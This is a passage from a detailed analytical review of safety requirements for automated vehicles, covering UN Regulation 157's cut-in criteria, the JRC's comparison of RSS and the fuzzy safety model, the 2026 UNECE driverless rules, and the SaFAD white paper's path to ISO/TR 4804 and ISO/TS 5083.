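In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), Mattas, Albano and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, describe four ways a regulator could set safety requirements. It could set an overall target, such as a number of deaths per hour, but a company would struggle to prove that it had met one. The regulator could set a target across a fixed set of traffic scenarios, weighted by how common each is. It could define the situations in which the car must not crash and let the manufacturer decide how it drives. Or it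 could prescribe how the car must drive.

Regulation 157 mostly defines situations, whereas RSS prescribes when the car must brake. Mattas and colleagues worry that arbitrary rules of that kind could force every manufacturer into the same mediocre design. However, a researcher can use RSS to define situations too, by simulating a driver who obeys it and treating every crash that this driver avoids as avoidable.

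For a lane-keeping car, the riskiest event is probably a slower vehicle cutting in just ahead. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision whenever

**time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s**

The time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car closing on another vehicle at speed c gets 0.35c closer before its brakes take hold, and another c²/12 closer while braking at 6 m/s² to match the other vehicle's speed. Dividing the sum of these distances by c gives the formula.

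If a car is travelling at 60 km/h and another vehicle cuts in front of it at 10 km/h, the closing speed is 13.9 m/s and the limit is 1.5 seconds, or a gap of 21 m. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the regulation treats the crash as unpreventable and requires only that the car reduce its severity. With the settings that Mattas and colleagues used, RSS requires about 42 m at the same speeds. Much of the difference is because RSS allows for the other vehicle braking to a stop, while the regulation's formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed.

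An appendix to the regulation gives a second definition of avoidable crashes, based on a simulated "competent and careful" human driver. This driver tolerates a neighbouring vehicle wandering 0.375 m within its lane, and notices a cut-in once the vehicle has moved a further 0.72 m. The driver then takes 0.75 seconds to react, during which they only lift off the accelerator. Braking takes another 0.6 seconds to build up to 7.6 m/s². The driver does not brake hard while the time to collision is above 2 seconds. A manufacturer may use any software, provided that the car avoids every crash this driver would avoid.

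The regulation does include an industry model, the simulated driver. It came from a trade association, the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, rather than from one company with patents on it, and it sets a level of performance without prescribing how to reach it.

### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

Both definitions in Regulation 157 describe a driver who waits for an emergency. Good drivers often anticipate one. They see a car in the next lane closing on a lorry, guess that the car may be about to pull out, and ease off. Mattas and colleagues therefore built an alternative, the fuzzy safety model. Fuzzy logic lets a condition be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. As danger rises on one such scale, the simulated driver brakes gently, at up to 3 m/s². A second scale measures how close the situation is to an emergency, and as it rises the driver brakes harder, from 3 up to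 6 m/s².

They compared four models: the regulation's formula, its careful driver, RSS and their own. The first comparison used a large set of simulated cut-ins with different speeds for both vehicles, different gaps between them and different rates at which the other vehicle moved across. The second used the 99 most severe cut-ins from drone recordings of real traffic on German motorways near Cologne, those in which the time to collision fell to 5 seconds or less. The recordings contain no crashes, so a human driver had avoided a collision in all 99, and a good model should classify them all as avoidable.

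A model could pass that test by braking at everything, so they also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars in neighbouring lanes where neither car changed lane. Any braking there was unnecessary.

| | Regulation's formula | Careful driver | RSS | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cut-ins wrongly classed as unavoidable (of 99) | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairs with unnecessary braking (of 243,897) | 0 | 3 | 786 | 15,782 |

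The first row shows a weakness in the regulation. In every case that its two models classed as unavoidable, the real driver had avoided a crash without braking harder than 3 m/s². A car could therefore have met the regulation and still crashed in a situation where an ordinary driver only slowed down.

RSS does well in the first row because it reacts to stopping distances and sideways movement before an emergency develops. In the second row, it braked unnecessarily for only 0.3% of the pairs, against 6.5% for the fuzzy model, but it braked hard, in one case shedding 25 m/s (90 km/h). The fuzzy model's braking was mostly mild and much closer to that of the human drivers, who slowed down in 190,063 of the pairs, though no doubt often for other reasons. Braking hard for a car that is only driving alongside would surprise the driver behind.

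The count of 786 depends on the parameters. Mattas and colleagues let each car accelerate sideways at up to 1 m/s², and with these settings two cars driving straight ahead side by side need 1.4 m between them. A lower acceleration limit would have produced fewer false alarms but might have missed a few real cut-ins. Mattas and colleagues doubt that other values would change the overall pattern, because their version of RSS either brakes fully or does nothing.

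The simulations also showed RSS causing crashes. In some cases, a fast car is about to pass a much slower one that is drifting very gradually towards its lane. If the fast car holds its speed, it gets safely past before their paths cross. RSS makes it brake, which keeps it alongside the slower car long enough for the two to collide. None of the other three models crashed in these cases. In another set of runs, at very high speeds, the RSS car hit a leading car that braked much harder than the assumed 6 m/s². Mattas and colleagues accept that a more cautious value would have prevented these crashes.

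They were testing their own model and used only 99 cut-ins, though they did not tune the model to the data. A more basic limitation is that every recorded cut-in ended safely, so the comparison can show that a standard is too lenient but not that it demands the impossible. The comparison is therefore much stronger evidence against the regulation's original models than for RSS or the fuzzy model.

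Regulators had proposals for both RSS and the fuzzy model when they amended Regulation 157 and raised its top speed to 130 km/h. The amended text offers the fuzzy model alongside the careful driver as a measure of performance, but omits RSS. This may be partly because the Commission had researchers who could test an industry proposal and write a rival to it.

### From formulas to safety cases

A formula for cut-ins suits a car that stays in one motorway lane. A driverless taxi in a city meets more kinds of situation than anyone can list, so instead of setting a formula, regulators have asked manufacturers for an argument that the vehicle is safe.

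The European Union did this first with Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer needs approval from an authority before it sells the vehicle. The authority audits the company's safety management, examines its evidence and runs tests, and the company must report on safety after the launch. The European Commission's draft *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021) begins with a template for the information document that a manufacturer files about its system.

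On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. It has two parallel texts because countries belong to two different agreements. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals.

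The new rules keep the careful driver of Regulation 157 as a general principle. The January draft, as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), requires a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", and the manufacturer has to show that it does. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must run a safety management system, validate the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case covering the whole driving task. It must then monitor the cars in service and report what it finds.

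Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' record *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The law firm Sidley's briefing, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise describes a structured argument in place of a single "bright-line performance metric". RSS therefore has no obvious place as a threshold that every car must meet. A company could cite RSS in its own safety case, but would then have to defend the values it chose. One annex does resemble the checklist in IEEE 2846, since it lists behaviours to expect from pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

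This makes the inspector's job harder. Under the original Regulation 157, an inspector could calculate that a car travelling at 60 km/h had to cope with a slow vehicle cutting in 21 m ahead, and then test whether it did. Under the new rules, the company proposes how to show that its car matches a careful driver, and the authority has to know enough to object. The carmakers' international organisation, OICA, said it was satisfied with the result.

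UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described the regulations as approved, but No. 185 is not yet law. The United Nations sent the draft to governments on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). As of early December 2026, almost two months of that period remain. In September the World Forum's working party adopted a non-binding guide to interpreting both texts. In November the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and three other governments proposed a second phase of work, with final drafts of amendments due by January 2029. China has already drawn on the global text, Regulation No. 26, at home. Its industry ministry says that GB 44721-2026 covers all the regulation's core technical requirements.

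### The United States and the Arizona metrics

In the United States, the closest RSS came to federal policy was its listing, with other company models, in a December 2020 notice from NHTSA. The agency has adopted none of them.

The model had more influence on voluntary documents. In its information report J3206, SAE International (2021) compiled a common set of safety principles for developers. It drew on at least nine sources, including the RSS paper, "Safety First for Automated Driving", a RAND report and UN proposals. According to Mobileye, RAND cited RSS as a way to create a "safety envelope" around a car, which RAND considers necessary for "roadmanship", or driving well among other people. These references helped to spread the idea of a safe distance that a computer can check, but they don't oblige anyone to keep one.

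Arizona's Institute of Automated Mobility tried to use RSS to measure how cars behave on real roads. The state, where several companies were testing driverless cars, set up the institute with Intel as a founding partner. The institute based its research on RSS and proposed a set of metrics. One counts how often a car gets closer to another than the RSS safe distance, and another records whether it then makes the proper response. An outsider with a roadside camera can observe both without access to the car's software.

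However, the camera cannot supply the parameters, so the institute would have to choose its own values. At 30 m/s, a car following 60 m behind another violates RSS under the cautious settings from the earlier worked example, which require 103 m, but complies under the brisk ones, which require 39 m. If the institute's values differed from the company's, a "violation" might mean only that the institute and the company had made different assumptions about how hard the car in front could brake. If the institute applied the same values to every car, the metric could still help compare one company's cars with another's, or with human drivers.

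### RSS in software and cars

Baidu was the first large company outside Intel to take up RSS. It agreed to build the model into Apollo, its open platform for automated driving, and to work with Mobileye to check it against Chinese driving styles and road situations. TelecomTV's *Baidu to integrate Mobileye's Responsibility Sensitive Safety Model into Apollo Program* quotes the plan's rationale that a probabilistic model is not enough where lives are at stake, so a separate layer of fixed rules should sit on top of the AI's decisions. Baidu demonstrated an implementation at CES in January 2019, and Mobileye calls it the first with open source code. Valeo made a vaguer commitment to work on policies that would help safety standards spread and to fund public research on RSS.

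Intel released a C++ library of RSS functions, and Gaßmann, Oboril and colleagues presented it in *Towards Standardization of AV Safety* at an IEEE conference in Paris in June 2019. Jack Weast, who would soon chair the IEEE committee, was one of the twelve authors. Published code is stronger evidence of adoption than a press release because engineers elsewhere can run it and find its faults. Haydon and colleagues describe one such fault, a rule misapplied at an intersection.

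Mobileye's own cars are the most important example of RSS in use. *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) describes RSS as the basis of the driving policy in the company's automated vehicles, running on its EyeQ chips. In the same document, Mobileye invites outsiders to find a situation that RSS cannot handle, though Koopman and colleagues had already published several in 2019.

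The 2020 slides place safety in a layer "living outside of Machine Learning", but the reliability of sensing is still statistical. Mobileye aimed for at most one sensing error leading to an RSS violation per 10 million hours of driving. It planned to use two independent sensing systems, one of which uses only cameras. If their errors are unrelated, each needs to go only about 3,200 hours between errors, because 3,200 squared is roughly 10 million. Mobileye aimed for 10,000 hours each to leave a margin.

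That goal is a hundred times less strict than the figure used in the original paper's argument, one error in a billion hours. It still depends on the two systems failing independently, but some conditions, such as heavy rain, could impair both at once.

Mobileye also wanted to put RSS into human-driven cars. Today's emergency braking systems wait until a crash is close and then brake hard. In the slides, Mobileye proposes a system that would brake earlier and more smoothly whenever the driver got closer than the RSS distance, with a limit on jerk, the rate at which braking changes. This partly answers the JRC's complaint about all-or-nothing braking, although JRC researchers also limited jerk in their version of RSS and still found the braking too hard.

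Mobileye now pursues driverless service mainly through partners. Its driving system is in the ID. Buzz AD, the electric van that Volkswagen and Uber said in April 2025 they would bring to Los Angeles as a robotaxi.

Changes in learned driving software have made it harder to add a separate checker such as RSS. RSS requires the position and speed of every nearby road user. Older systems compute that list before they plan a path. An end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into a planned path, doesn't have to produce this list. To check such a system with RSS, a company has to run a second perception system, and the checker is only as good as that system. Regulators are starting to consider how to test end-to-end designs. On 10 November 2026, China's automotive standards committee published six draft guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end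 driving systems, and gave the public a month to comment.

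## The 2019 white paper "Safety First for Automated Driving"

Eleven companies published "Safety First for Automated Driving" (SaFAD) on 2 July 2019. RSS deals only with driving decisions, but SaFAD also covers sensors, maps, brakes, power supplies, hackers, inattentive drivers and testing. It has no theorem and very few numbers. It sets out a method for working down from a general safety goal to the parts of a car, and then for testing whether the car meets the goal.

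### Who wrote it

The eleven companies were the car makers Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon, the map maker HERE, and the technology companies Baidu and Intel. Volkswagen owned Audi, and several of the others held shares in HERE, so the eleven were not fully independent of one another. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) lists 46 authors, of whom eleven worked for BMW, eight for Aptiv and two for Intel. Project slides with the same title, hosted by the Bavarian business association vbw (2019), describe a whole team of 60 specialists, who started work in autumn 2018.

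The list of authors includes no regulator, insurer, university or independent test body. Wood and colleagues drew their principles mainly from the recommendations of public authorities and consumer associations, including a UN working group, American accident investigators and the British insurers' research centre, Thatcham. But the companies decided which recommendations to use and how to word them.

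On launch day, VentureBeat listed developers that were missing, including Waymo, General Motors' Cruise, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Nvidia, China's Pony.ai and Russia's Yandex. Waymo was probably the greatest loss, because a summary of known methods would have gained a lot from the company with the most practice in using them. Wood and colleagues wrote that automated driving had no state of the art because such systems "do not yet exist", while Waymo was already carrying more than 1,000 riders with a fleet of over 600 cars. Their claim is defensible because most of those cars still had a safety driver. A spokesperson for the group told VentureBeat that participation had been open to anyone who asked, and that more companies were welcome to join.

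### From principles to parts

The method starts from positive risk balance, the requirement that automated driving cause less harm overall than human driving. Twelve principles come next.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Safe operation | The car copes with failing parts, or gives the driver enough time to take over |
| Safety layer | The system recognises its limits and reduces the risk when it reaches them |
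| Operational design domain | The system notices when it is about to leave its ODD, and handles typical situations inside it |
| Behaviour in traffic | The car follows traffic rules and behaves in ways that others can predict |
| User responsibility | Users know which tasks remain theirs and are alert enough to do them |
| Vehicle-initiated handover | Takeover requests are clear, and the car reduces the risk itself if the driver ignores one |
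| Operator-initiated handover | Switching the system on or off takes a deliberate action |
| Interdependency between operator and system | The assessment includes automation's effects on the driver, even just after it ends |
| Safety assessment | Testing shows that the car meets its safety goals |
| Data recording | The car records the system's status in an incident, within privacy law |
| Security | The system resists attack |
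| Passive safety | The car protects occupants in new kinds of crash and new seating positions |

From these, Wood and colleagues derive thirteen capabilities. Seven are for normal driving. The car must find its location, perceive its surroundings, predict what others will do, plan a lawful path without collisions, follow it, communicate with other road users, and detect when its own performance drops. They call these seven "fail-safe" because the car can lose one without serious danger if something else covers the loss. The other six, called "fail-degraded", provide that cover. They include safely handing control to the driver and continuing to drive with reduced abilities, and they must keep working after a fault until the system can switch off.

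Wood and colleagues describe twenty "elements" that these capabilities require, from cameras and maps to the power supply. One of them, the mode manager, decides whether the car drives normally, drives in a limited way or stops. A generic architecture shows which element sends information to which, and adds monitors that report faults and weak performance to the mode manager. If the car can't do without an element, it needs a second one, preferably of a different design, so that one fault does not disable both. In the example of a "highway pilot" for speeds up to 130 km/h, nearly everything comes in pairs, including the sensors, the planner and the mode manager. After a failure, the car can continue in its lane at 80 km/h.

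Duplication costs money, and caution makes a car less useful. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that a system that switches itself off at the slightest doubt is safe but rarely available, while one that never switches off is not safe enough. They give no rule for choosing a point between these extremes.

Testing is the final stage. Verification checks that the car and its parts meet their written requirements. Validation checks that the car is safe in use, including in situations that nobody wrote down, because engineers cannot list every combination of conditions such as sun angle and pedestrians' clothing. Wood and colleagues took this approach from the 2019 version of the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, and extended it from driver assistance to Levels 3 and 4.

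### One principle in a traffic jam

The principle of vehicle-initiated handover shows how the stages connect. Wood and colleagues apply their method to four imaginary products. The simplest is a Level 3 "traffic jam pilot", which follows another vehicle at up to 60 km/h on a road with separate carriageways and never changes lanes. It operates only in daylight and dry weather, at temperatures above freezing.

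Suppose the front sensor begins to fail while the driver is reading. Under the white paper's design, the following should happen:

1. A monitor, which watches the front sensor, the driver, the brakes and the power supply, reports the fault to the mode manager.
2. Other sensors tell the mode manager whether the driver is in the seat with open eyes.
3. The display asks the driver to take over, probably with a sound as well.
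4. If the driver responds with a deliberate action, the system hands over control and switches off.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop in its lane, braking for the vehicle ahead, and then switches off.

The white paper names an element that supports each step, so an engineer could use the list to discover that, say, nobody had designed a way to detect a sleeping driver. But Wood and colleagues never state how many seconds a driver needs. The white paper calls for a "sufficient time frame" in its principles and "enough time" in its section on displays, and its section on testing includes the question of whether the response times are adequate.

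"Safety First for Automated Driving" doesn't give a braking rate for the stop either. At 4 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 35 m and four seconds to stop. In one version of the manoeuvre, the car follows the last valid path it calculated before the fault while it brakes.

Stopping in lane may be acceptable in a traffic jam, but it is also the highway pilot's last resort, when the traffic behind may be doing 130 km/h in the dark. Deactivating on a motorway is risky because it means either disturbing a driver who isn't paying attention or stopping in a live lane. Wood and colleagues understate this risk when they argue that a car is in danger if it wrongly determines that it is inside its ODD, but not if it wrongly determines that it is outside, because it then deactivates.

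To test the handover, engineers would move from simulation to a driving simulator, and then to a test track, first with safety drivers, then with experts and finally with trained customers. They would repeat the track stages on public roads before monitoring the cars that customers drive. Here the white paper does give a threshold, citing an older code of practice that calls for 20 test subjects per scenario, all of whom must react adequately. This is a weak test, because if one driver in ten would mishandle the request, all 20 subjects would still succeed about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The code claims no more than "a basic indication of validity", and it was written with driver assistance in mind, where the driver should already be watching the road.

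### Better than which driver?

The idea of positive risk balance comes from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which in June 2017 recommended a positive balance compared with human driving. In the white paper's abstract, the comparison is with "the average human driving performance".

Any comparison with the average human driver depends on which average is used. Wood and colleagues begin with the figure that human error causes 94% of serious crashes in the United States. That can't show that machines would do better, because machines also make errors. Their figures for the distance between crashes are more useful. German drivers travel about 300,000 km between crashes of any kind and drive 700,000 km in a lifetime. Fatal crashes occur once every 228 million km in the United States and once every 661 million km on the German Autobahn.

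Suppose an automated car has one fatal crash every 400 million km, or 2.5 per billion km. The table compares this rate with three human baselines.

| Human baseline | Distance between fatal crashes | Fatal crashes per billion km | The automated car has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver, United States | 228 million km | 4.4 | 43% fewer |
| Average driver, Autobahn | 661 million km | 1.5 | 65% more |
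| Careful driver, Autobahn (assumed half the average risk) | 1,322 million km | 0.76 | 3.3 times as many |

The car's record is the same in every row, but its risk balance is clearly positive in the first row and clearly negative in the second. The last row assumes, for illustration, that a sober, rested and attentive driver runs half the average risk. This also matches a stricter goal stated by Michael O'Brien, who co-wrote the white paper, in HERE's *How the automotive industry is putting safety first for automated driving*. He said that automated cars should be at least twice as safe as human-driven ones. The white paper sets no such target.

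The American figure seems too favourable to human drivers. The national death rate given earlier equals one death every 115 to 146 million km, and crashes with several deaths explain only a little of the difference. Correcting the figure would make the automated car compare even better with human drivers in the first row.

Wood and colleagues settle part of the problem by aiming to beat the average human driver "within the same ODD", so a motorway system has to beat motorway drivers. That is the right comparison, and for motorways it is the harder one, but it needs data that hardly anyone has. To judge the traffic jam pilot, a company would have to know how often people crash in slow, dry, daytime motorway traffic behind another vehicle, and how far they drive in those conditions. According to the vbw slides, average performance differs between Europe, the United States and China, between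 types of road, and with the weather and the driver's age.

The average also includes drunk, exhausted and texting drivers. UN regulators have since chosen a stricter standard, a competent and careful driver.

The white paper also leaves open what to count. Its glossary defines a positive risk balance by the number of crashes, while its main text emphasises severe ones. Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose that, over the same distance in a city, human drivers kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the balance is positive, but pedestrian deaths rise by a quarter. Wood and colleagues allow a slightly negative balance only in rare scenarios, but they set no separate test for pedestrians or cyclists.

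### How much testing is enough

Wood and colleagues accept that test driving alone can't demonstrate a positive risk balance, because serious crashes are too rare. They therefore combine test driving with tests of chosen scenarios and with monitoring after the cars go on sale.

"Safety First for Automated Driving" gives only one figure for test driving, "several million kilometers" for the highway pilot. The figure is based on a proposal to do at least as much driving as for current Level 2 systems. This is odd, because the paper argues elsewhere that Level 3 needs a much more thorough assessment, since the driver may not be fully alert.

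Five million kilometres might be enough to show whether a car crashes less often than an average German driver, who would have about 17 crashes of all kinds over that distance, though probably fewer on motorways. The comparison is indirect, because a safety driver takes over before a crash and engineers must then work out what the car would have done. To show with 95% confidence that the car has fatal crashes no more often than Autobahn drivers do, a company would need to drive it about 2 billion km without one, which is 400 times as far.

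Scenario tests have to make up much of the difference. Ten factors with five possible values each give almost 10 million combinations, so engineers would sort situations into equivalence classes, groups in which they expect the car to perform alike, and test a few cases from each. This works only if that expectation is right. If a dark coat and a low sun together keep the camera from detecting a pedestrian, but engineers have put that combination in a class with easier ones, a few samples will probably miss it. Wood and colleagues suggest grouping situations by how common, severe and controllable they are, but they offer no way to check that the cases in a class are alike.

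Wood and colleagues conclude that simulation can't replace all road testing. For example, a test track can't reproduce heavy fog, and simulated sensors represent it poorly. They say engineers should judge whether a simulator is accurate enough by asking whether removing its simplifications would change a test's result, and by comparing a sample of difficult cases with real driving. They add that any final statement about the car's safety must allow for the simulator's errors.

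Wood and colleagues recommend testing the planner mainly in simulation because its input is only a list of objects and their properties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued almost the opposite in the RSS paper, because other drivers react to what the car does. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that simulated road users must behave realistically and propose using real driving data, but they don't explain how to check that simulated drivers react as real ones would.

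After release, a company would watch its cars on the road, collect situations it had not considered, and update the software. New software could first run in a car without controlling it, so engineers could compare its decisions with those of the current version. Each proposed change would get an internal score from 1, for no effect on safety, to 4, for an immediate danger with no solution ready. The company would switch the feature off at a score of 4.

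Field monitoring is sensible engineering, and the white paper's conclusion calls it "obligatory", though an earlier chapter only recommends it. It also means some of the evidence for a positive risk balance arrives after customers have started using the cars. Before release, the approval body and the manufacturer would decide together which tests are relevant. After release, the manufacturer would score its own problems, and Wood and colleagues propose no duty to report the results to a regulator or publish them.

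### Neural networks

An appendix covers deep neural networks, the trained software that many developers use to recognise objects. Wood and colleagues discuss only networks that learn from labelled examples, and their example is a network that detects cars, cyclists and pedestrians. They divide development into four stages, in which a team defines the network's task, specifies its data and design, trains and evaluates it, and monitors it in use. Each stage produces documents for the safety case.

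The practical advice is more specific here than elsewhere in the white paper. For example, someone has to decide whether a person on a Segway counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, because inconsistent labels make the network unreliable. Categories that are too fine, such as "child" and "grown-up person", are hard for a network to separate, while categories that are too broad give the planner too little information about the object.

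During training, a network learns by reducing a score for its errors, called the loss. An ordinary loss may not account for how dangerous each error is, so it might penalise a missed pedestrian no more than a missed parked car. Wood and colleagues suggest adding safety requirements to the loss where engineers can measure them, and testing the trained network against those requirements whether or not the loss includes them.

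"Safety First for Automated Driving" describes several ways a neural network can fail on the road. The network produces an output even when the input is unlike anything in its training data, and its confidence scores tend to be high even when the scene is unclear. It may rely on features unrelated to the object, and small changes in conditions can make it less accurate. The white paper proposes surrounding the network with "observers", programs that compare the input with the training data or reject implausible results, such as an object of impossible size. A simpler checker can take over when the network's output is no longer reliable enough. The white paper does not specify how reliable the output must be and mentions the required detection rate only as a question for the developer to answer.

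Wood and colleagues exclude end-to-end systems. Their method depends on dividing the car into elements and testing them separately, and they note that engineers can't take a learned component apart and must test it as a whole. A company that uses one network for both perception and planning couldn't follow much of the method.

### What the white paper took from RSS

Some news reports overstated the white paper's connection to RSS. MobileSyrup (2019) called the paper an extension of Intel's model, and Robotics and Automation News' *Auto industry leaders publish new automated driving safety framework* reported that it builds on RSS. Wood and colleagues never mention RSS by name, and most of what they take from it is in about two pages on drive planning, one of the twenty elements.

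Those pages borrow heavily from RSS. Wood and colleagues describe formal rules as a promising solution and cite two examples, the RSS paper and the Rulebooks approach. They adopt the RSS terms for a dangerous situation, the danger threshold and the proper response. They also ask for safe distances ahead and to the side, caution where the view is blocked, and right of way that is "given, not taken". But the pages contain no distance formula or parameter values. Wood and colleagues add that someone still has to evaluate how such rules affect real traffic, and that driving too defensively could itself cause a safety incident.

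"Safety First for Automated Driving" also recommends that the car allow for other people's worst "reasonable" behaviour, which is similar to the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour later defined in IEEE 2846. Jack Weast, one of the paper's two Intel authors, soon chaired the committee that developed that standard.

The borrowed rules seem to have had little effect on the white paper's own examples. The traffic jam pilot, for example, is allowed to assume that the vehicle ahead will continue as it is until it does something different. RSS doesn't permit that assumption. With the cautious settings used earlier, it requires a gap of about 44 m at 60 km/h in case the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

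Under a legal notice at the front, the white paper gives readers no licence to any company's intellectual property. A developer who wanted to follow its planning advice using the RSS formulas would still have had to consider Mobileye's patents.

### Traceability and proof

The abstract modestly describes the white paper as a summary of "widely known" methods for design and testing. In the joint press release, Intel's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*, the companies went much further, claiming to offer, for the first time, a system of clear traceability that "proves" automated vehicles to be safer than the average driver.

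Not every partner repeated the claim. Mercedes-Benz's *Safety First for Automated Driving* describes traceability from the main goal, being safer than the average driver, down to the safety objectives of individual components, which is a fair description of what the method attempts. Aptiv's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving* also seems to omit the sentence with "proves", although the next sentence still begins "It is also the first time".

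Traceability records why each part is in the car, but proving that the car is safe would also require numbers. A company would have to set a maximum crash rate for the whole car, divide it among the elements, measure how often each one fails, and account for failures that happen together. "Safety First for Automated Driving" does none of this. It explicitly leaves out tracing the ISO 26262 integrity levels down through the system and states that its approach does not define a product that is "complete and safe".

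Even the tracing has gaps. Passive safety is one of the twelve principles, but Wood and colleagues don't consider airbags or seat-belt tensioners. Data recording is another, but none of the twenty elements is a recorder. The examples also contain errors. The car park pilot's top speed is 10 km/h in its definition but 60 km/h in a later section, and the traffic jam pilot has a stopping manoeuvre whose number isn't in the list of manoeuvres. These errors are easy to fix, but anyone who had followed the examples from beginning to end should have found them.

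Lanyi and Syguda (2019), two engineers at Continental, described the white paper more cautiously than the press release did. Their slides for a workshop in Budapest, also titled *Safety First for Automated Driving*, call the content a minimum basis that the partners share, and add that a complete safety case always needs further measures for the specific product. They label this an antitrust note, presumably because competitors who agree on how to build their products can draw scrutiny from competition authorities. The same concern, along with fear of liability, probably explains why the white paper says it is not a minimum or maximum standard and reserves each company's right to depart from it.

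The white paper doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so a company could follow all twelve principles and still not know whether its car was safe enough to sell. Readers could easily miss the white paper's reservations. The World Economic Forum (2019) told its audience that the principles detail the capabilities a self-driving car must have before anyone can consider it "safe".

O'Brien's interview with HERE partly answers that objection. He said that existing standards did not cover automated driving, and that the companies wanted to set out shared technical ambitions without prescribing how to build a system. A second version would begin creating standards "against which we can be held to account". Wood and colleagues wanted that version, which became ISO/TR 4804, to define solutions for testing in the detail that the first version lacked, perhaps with confidence levels and combinations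 of test methods.

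## From white paper to ISO/TR 4804 and ISO/TS 5083

ISO published the second version of the white paper as ISO/TR 4804 in December 2020, 17 months after the first. According to the vbw slides, the companies had applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September 2019 and planned a first workshop on the new text for that November. Fifteen months from application to publication is quick for a committee, but a technical report contains no requirements, so there was less to disagree about.

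ISO names no editor and credits the text to its committee for road vehicles. In *Wanted*, Nicolai Martin (2021), then BMW's senior vice president for automated driving, lists the employers of just under 50 experts who contributed to the ISO work. They include most of the original eleven companies and newcomers such as Toyota, Honda, Renault, Bosch and Nvidia. They also include the German testing company TÜV Süd and the University of Warwick, whose involvement partly makes up for the white paper's lack of any university or independent test body. Martin names no regulator, insurer or road-safety group, and Waymo is still missing.

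### What ISO kept, cut and added in 2020

ISO's technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), follows the white paper closely. It has twelve principles, the same thirteen capabilities in the same order, and the same twenty elements, from perception sensors to the communication network. The material on neural networks and the four imaginary products are still at the back. Many of the visible changes are to names. For instance, the traffic jam pilot became a "traffic jam chauffeur system", and "user responsibility" became the more neutral "role of user".

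The largest cut was a section on the law. In it, Wood and colleagues had summarised the rules in several parts of the world, called for a single national framework in the United States, and urged governments to adapt their laws to "promote and enable the mass production" of automated cars. Such lobbying would have looked odd in an ISO document.

ISO/TR 4804 added cybersecurity to the title but cut the section on it from about six pages to about one. The white paper had explained why hackers matter to safety and how to defend against them because no approved standard on the subject existed. The dedicated standard, ISO/SAE 21434, was still a committee draft at the time, and ISO/TR 4804 puts its number in the section heading. The shorter section is probably no loss, since it is sensible to refer engineers to a specialist standard.

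ISO added a second goal, the "avoidance of unreasonable risk", to the white paper's overall goal of a positive risk balance. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society would judge unacceptable in its context. The addition could matter a good deal in cases like the earlier example of a city where total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise. The risk balance there is positive, but a reviewer could still call the added risk to pedestrians unreasonable.

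The more detailed testing methods that Wood and colleagues had promised, perhaps with confidence levels, are harder to find. ISO/TR 4804 names five challenges for testing:

- showing statistically that the system is safe
- testing it together with a driver, especially during takeovers
- allowing for scenarios that nobody has thought of
- covering many variants of one system
- validating parts that rely on machine learning

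The testing chapter gives each challenge a matching "solution", but its headings otherwise follow the white paper's almost one for one, and none mentions confidence levels. The white paper now had ISO's name and a wider group of contributors, but its content had not changed very much.

### Working Group 13

On 11 December 2020, about a week after publishing the technical report, ISO opened a project to replace it with a technical specification, which can contain requirements. ISO gave the job to a new group, Working Group 13, and BMW led the project. Martin wrote that experts from more than 50 manufacturers and suppliers were taking part, and that BMW had a responsibility to "not just call for international standards in this area, but also set them".

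Both of the group's convenors, who run its meetings, have come from BMW. Simon Fürst was convenor from December 2020 to December 2022, according to a speaker biography from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB, 2023). Florian Raisch, one of the white paper's 46 authors, succeeded him in January 2023, according to Automotive IQ's *Florian Raisch*. A third BMW employee, Moritz Schneider, chairs the group responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, according to Hengl's *Interview with Moritz Schneider*.

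Having a colleague in the chair helps a company during drafting, but BMW could not write whatever it liked. The experts came through national delegations, and the national bodies had to approve the text. In *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, Ward writes that his company, the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, led the British delegation, and he counts regulatory bodies among the collaborators.

ISO/TS 5083 took 52 months from the start of the project to publication, more than three times as long as ISO/TR 4804. The comment period on a committee draft closed in July 2023, the final draft followed in November 2024, and ISO published the specification on 28 April 2025. ISO withdrew ISO/TR 4804 the next day.

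### Requirements, and who can read them

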